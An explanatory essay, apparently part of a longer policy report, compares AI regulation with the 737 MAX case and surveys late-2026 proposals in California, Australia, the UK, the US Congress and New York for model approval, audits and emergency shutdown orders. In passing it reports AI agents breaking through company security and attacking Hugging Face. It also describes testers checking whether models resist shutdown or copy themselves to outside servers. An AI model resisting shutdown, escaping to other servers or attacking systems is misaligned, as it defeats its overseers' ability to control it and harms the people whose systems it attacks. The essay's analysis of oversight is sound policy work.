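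The 737 MAX is an imperfect comparison for AI. The FAA had detailed standards and decades of experience, whereas AI developers largely write their own standards, and neither the EU nor any US state has to approve a model before its release. Investigators could also recover flight recorders and trace both crashes to MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, but they might never find out which AI model had helped with an attack. On the other hand, some delegation may be unavoidable when a company understands its product better than the regulator does, and flying became very safe during the decades when manufacturers did checks for the FAA.

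The FAA also had a warning before the second crash. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, it estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA had warned pilots and expected new software, so it let the plane keep flying. It could have grounded the MAX at any time, but didn't until three days after the Ethiopian crash, when most other countries had already done so.

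## Should regulators approve models and be able to stop them?

In November 2026, experts advising California's governor, the Australian government and a committee of the UK House of Commons each proposed stronger duties on frontier developers. The Californian and British proposals would also let officials stop a dangerous model. None of the proposals had become law by December 2026.

### What changes when the developer doesn't decide alone

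Under a duty to disclose, a developer decides whether to release a model and then explains its decision. Because it earns money from the release, it has a reason to interpret unclear test results favourably. A stronger law can give the decision to an official who gains nothing from the release, or it can require the company to show that its model is safe enough instead of requiring the state to show that it is dangerous.

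The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model gives beginners some help growing a virus, and two groups of experts disagree about how much. The model goes on sale if the state has to prove danger, but if the company has to prove safety, it stays off the market until someone runs a better test.

If a company needs approval before release, it also gains nothing by skipping a test, because it can't sell the model until a regulator has seen the results. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, a company gained about $267 million by skipping a 30-day test, and a fine deterred it only if officials were likely enough to discover and prove the breach. A company could release a model without approval, but everyone would see that it had done so. Approval is much harder to enforce for internal deployment, because outsiders can't see when it starts.

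### California's plan

Newsom commissioned the Californian proposals on 18 September, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that had broken through companies' security. Some of the measures he asked officials to consider, including a "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

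The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on why AI companies might cut corners.

The main recommendation is that the state set baseline safety standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A company could then no longer comply by writing a weak framework and following it. Newsom's office says the standards would apply to all AI companies, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises a report by Anadolu Agency, describes them as duties on major developers. A bill would have to settle whether they cover small companies with dangerous models.

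Independent verifiers would turn the standards into tests, run them during training, development and deployment, and give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, as researchers did for the factories in Gujarat.

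The report recommends giving companies 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. OpenAI would have missed a 48-hour deadline in the Medicare case, but California's current definition of an incident probably doesn't cover that breach. The report also recommends widening the definition, which would make more difference in a case like this than the shorter deadline.

The most unusual recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit this use if it threatened a catastrophe. The state could fairly easily check the reported amount against a company's records. It would be harder to tell when a model is designing its successor without human input, because a company could have an engineer approve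 each step without really understanding it.

Newsom's office doesn't describe a general duty to get the state's approval before each release. A proposed California ballot measure would come closer to that. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, it would create a commission that certifies frontier companies every year and can, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities.

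From 7 December, California's legislators can propose bills based on the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Newsom's order has also sped up the existing laws on auditors. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The criteria should be ready eight months before Illinois's audits begin, so auditors there could borrow from them.

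### A shutdown order, step by step

UA.News and the Emirati newspaper article Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describe how an emergency order would work in California:

1. **Preparation:** The company plans with its cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers regularly check the plan, including whether the model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.
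2. **First response:** If something goes wrong, the company has to contain the model. The state steps in only if the company can't or won't.
3. **Evidence:** Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
4. **Order:** Officials choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the order takes effect at once.
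5. **Challenge:** The company can ask a court to suspend the order but must obey it in the meantime.
6. **Lifting:** Officials withdraw the order when the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

The company has to obey before a judge hears its side because a court case takes days or weeks, and an escaped agent can do damage in hours. But a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, and a governor could abuse the power to punish a company that criticised him. Court review limits both problems, though only after the order has done some harm. The rule that officials must use the least restrictive measure should help more. If agents escape from a test, for example, officials could order the company to stop the test without switching off the public chatbot.

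An emergency shutdown power would probably have made little difference in the attack on Hugging Face. It took more than a week for anyone to learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and state officials couldn't have ordered the company to stop before then. Once OpenAI knew, officials would have needed an order only if the company had refused to act. The power therefore helps against an unwilling company, but it can't replace monitoring and prompt reports.

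### Models that nobody can switch off

Most people use a leading commercial model through computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can stop the model for everyone by switching it off there. Copies of an open-weight model run on users' own computers with no connection to the developer, so a shutdown order would end new downloads from the developer's website but leave every existing copy working.

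A government could also order hosting companies to delete the model's weights and cloud providers to stop running the model, but it couldn't find the private copies, many of them in other countries. Stolen weights cause the same problem, as would a model that had copied itself to outside servers. According to Al Bayan, the Californian report says that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

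Officials can stop a dangerous open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. This is one of the best arguments for requiring approval before release. A regulator that relies on monitoring can still have a hosted model switched off if it finds a problem in the first week. It would make sense for a law to demand stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access to the same model.

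This would place a heavier burden on open-weight developers, whose models let researchers and small companies work without depending on a few large suppliers. It also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. The UK Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, and that British law doesn't apply to most companies that build the most advanced models.

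### Australia's six requirements

The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. According to Piper Alderman, companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
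- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The duty to allow evaluation goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require evaluation. But none of the six requirements makes a company get the regulator's approval before releasing a model.

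The government's review of the Medicare breach also recommended considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. This could include a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If an AI model caused serious harm, a similar offence would require its developer to prove that it had taken adequate precautions. Prosecutors wouldn't have to reconstruct what went on inside the company, which is hard when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

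Australia has no draft law yet. The government still has to decide which companies the law covers, what counts as an incident and how large the penalties are. A parliamentary committee, whose early advice contained all six requirements, was due to publish its full report by 30 November. The government also plans further consultation.

### The UK committee's ten gaps

The UK has no law specifically on the safety of frontier models. In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The table shows where laws or codes elsewhere already cover these gaps, at least partly.

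| Gap in the UK | Where a rule exists |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | California defines catastrophic risk, but companies set their own risk levels |
| Legal power to get access to models | EU |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | EU Code, partly |
| Safety evidence before release | EU Code |
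| Mandatory incident reports | EU and California |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | EU |
| Safeguards for releases that can't be reversed | EU Code, only indirectly |
| Liability and redress | Mostly left to general law |
| Protection for whistleblowers | EU and California |

The committee wants a new regulator to fill many of these gaps. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the regulator could pause high-risk training and tests, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. These powers are broader than California's emergency order because officials could use them before a disaster was imminent. A company would also have to reassess a model after a material change to its abilities, safeguards or use, which might catch a late change like the one Boeing made to MCAS.

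Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the committee found that each company judges its own models, and that companies use different thresholds for what is safe enough. Their promise therefore means little unless someone else can decide what counts as unsafe. The committee wants ministers to decide this, using evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because ministers answer to Parliament.

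A Commons committee can only make recommendations. The government normally replies within two months, which would be around 18 January 2027. The committee has asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

### Bills in Washington and New York

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give the US government a power similar to California's proposed order. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new Commerce Department official could license independent organisations to assess developers, and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

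The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require companies to keep a way to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to permanently ban "superintelligence". Their definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance, so a court might have to decide whether a model on sale today qualifies.

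In September, Senate negotiators discussed another approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The company would bear the burden of proof, though Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the federal government block releases and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

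In New York, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would raise penalties to up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* says the bill would also require annual outside audits and cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales, which the current revenue test misses.

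Daily penalties make clear how to count a long violation, but they may still be too small. The company in the worked example earned about $8.9 million for each day it released its model early, so a fine of $3 million a day would take back only about a third of the gain, while a stop order would take back all of it.

| Proposal | Main new power | Status in December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
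| California's report | Emergency shutdown and state standards | Recommendation | A bill; legislators return on 7 December |
| Australia's plan | Mandatory evaluation and a new regulator | Government policy without a draft law | Consultation and drafting |
| UK committee's report | Pausing training and blocking deployment | Recommendation | Government reply, normally within two months |
| US Frontier Act | Suspending development | Not law | Reintroduction in January if the old Congress doesn't pass it |
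| US Senate draft | Proof of reasonable care and blocking releases | Not law | A bill in the new Congress if the old one doesn't act |
| New York's RAISE Act 2.0 | Daily fines and annual audits | Proposed | Votes in the legislature, then the governor |

### Governments that prefer to ask

The UK government still relies on cooperation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and set out principles of transparency, independent verification and public benefit. But he only asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit a year later, on 27–28 November 2027.

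The UK government's position on AI legislation has changed somewhat. In a written answer in April, Kanishka Narayan, now AI minister, told Parliament that officials should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary", while not relying on law alone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. His example supports building up expertise, but the inspectors also had laws to enforce.

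Voluntary testing has let AISI examine important models before release without waiting for Parliament to act, and companies may speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them. But AISI can't stop a release if the company disagrees with its findings. A member of the House of Lords complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before launch, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. Anthropic may have fixed the flaws or judged them minor, but without a regulator, it alone decided whether any fixes were good enough.

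The US administration is more firmly opposed to new rules. Reuters reported that President Trump said existing authorities had adequate tools to regulate technology companies. He has also dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The White House Accord he signed in September is voluntary.

In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Liam Byrne (2026) reports Burnham saying that people in leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him government needed to intervene. Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee and was questioning Burnham, pointed out in reply that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can sincerely want regulation and still keep embarrassing or sensitive findings from the public.

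### Would regulators know enough?

A regulator that doesn't understand a model may approve a dangerous one or hold back a safe one. Suppose regulators review 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster if it goes on sale unchanged. Holding back a safe model delays its launch by 30 days and loses the company $267 million in sales. These figures are invented, except where they draw on the earlier example.

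| | Skilled regulator | Weak regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models held, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe models held, out of 190 | 19 | 57 |
| Expected harm avoided | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Sales lost on safe models | $5.1 billion | $15.2 billion |

Approval does more good than harm with the skilled regulator, but the weak one makes things worse overall. The result also depends on how many models are dangerous. If only five of the 200 were, even the skilled regulator would cost slightly more in lost sales than it saved. So it would be better to require approval only for models that early tests suggest might be dangerous.

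Some governments are much closer to having this expertise than others. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. Its US counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press. On that budget, it would struggle to review every frontier model thoroughly.

Licensed verifiers could supply some of the missing skill. But the state would need enough experts of its own to check their work, or it could end up like the FAA, which delegated so much to Boeing that it couldn't judge MCAS independently. California's plan to get unredacted findings helps only if someone in the state government can understand them.

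This objection counts less against an emergency power than against routine approval. Officials can stop a model that is already attacking other people's computers without having to predict how it will behave. But they need to understand the situation quickly, so they should practise with the companies before an emergency.

### Delay, and who can afford it

TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recalled that critics of SB 1047 feared its safety tests would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. Requiring approval strengthens that worry because a company can't earn anything from a new model while it waits. A large developer can keep selling its old model, but a new company with one product and a few months of cash might not survive.

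In 2024, the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for mandatory but proportionate safety tests for high-risk models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). SCL reported that the committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

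Regulatory capture is a serious concern because few people know enough to write the rules, and many of them will at some point work for the companies that have to follow them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, co-led the 2025 study behind SB 53 and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In November he welcomed the new Californian report on the company's behalf. There is nothing improper about this.

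A law can limit delay by giving the regulator a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the company can go ahead unless the regulator has raised a specific objection. This gives a small company certainty, but it also shifts part of the burden back to the regulator, and a developer could exploit it by sending thousands of pages of results on the first day. The 30 days should therefore start only when the company has supplied everything the regulator needs.

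### Rivals abroad

If American developers have to wait for approval, Chinese developers may catch up. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, so a 30-day review would take up a twelfth to a sixth of that lead. The delays wouldn't necessarily add up from one model to the next, because a company could continue research while the regulator reviewed its latest model.

This reply doesn't work for limits on recursive self-improvement, because they would slow the research itself, and a foreign rival that ignored them could gain more with every generation of models. A government that imposed such limits alone would be taking a real risk, which is why Burnham wants an international agreement. But a lead is worth little if the company loses control of the model that produced it.

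Approval can at least put rivals on equal terms in the home market if it covers every company that sells there, as the EU's duties do. But nobody could stop Americans from downloading a Chinese company's open weights.

### When states give different orders

An emergency order from one state can affect the whole country. If California ordered a company to stop training a model, users in Texas would lose the next version too, even if Texan officials thought the model was safe. California has unusual influence because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to Newsom's order. Companies could respond by moving their headquarters, though California could probably still set conditions for selling to people in the state.

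A single federal regulator would avoid contradictory orders. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years while leaving laws on the use of AI in place, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The time limit would let Congress see whether the federal system worked before removing the states' powers permanently.

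In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators to set a national minimum and let states go further. ARI (2026), a Washington advocacy group that signed the letter, also wants the government rather than companies to set the standards. The case for letting states act is stronger for emergency powers than for paperwork, because if Congress gave the only shutdown power to a commerce secretary who never wanted to use it, no state could act instead. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by letting states order a short emergency stop while a federal court decided whether it should continue.

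### How much risk is too much?

A regulator needs a limit on acceptable risk to decide whether a model is safe enough, and experts don't agree on one. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. AISI warned Burnham that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said it remained "highly uncertain".

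If the law sets no limit on risk, the developer still has to choose how much to accept, and it makes that choice for people who gain nothing from its sales. A regulator could begin with narrower questions that experts can answer more reliably, such as whether outside testers could break the safeguards within two weeks, or whether the company can shut its model down. A model could pass both tests and still be dangerous, but failing either would give officials a good reason to delay its release.
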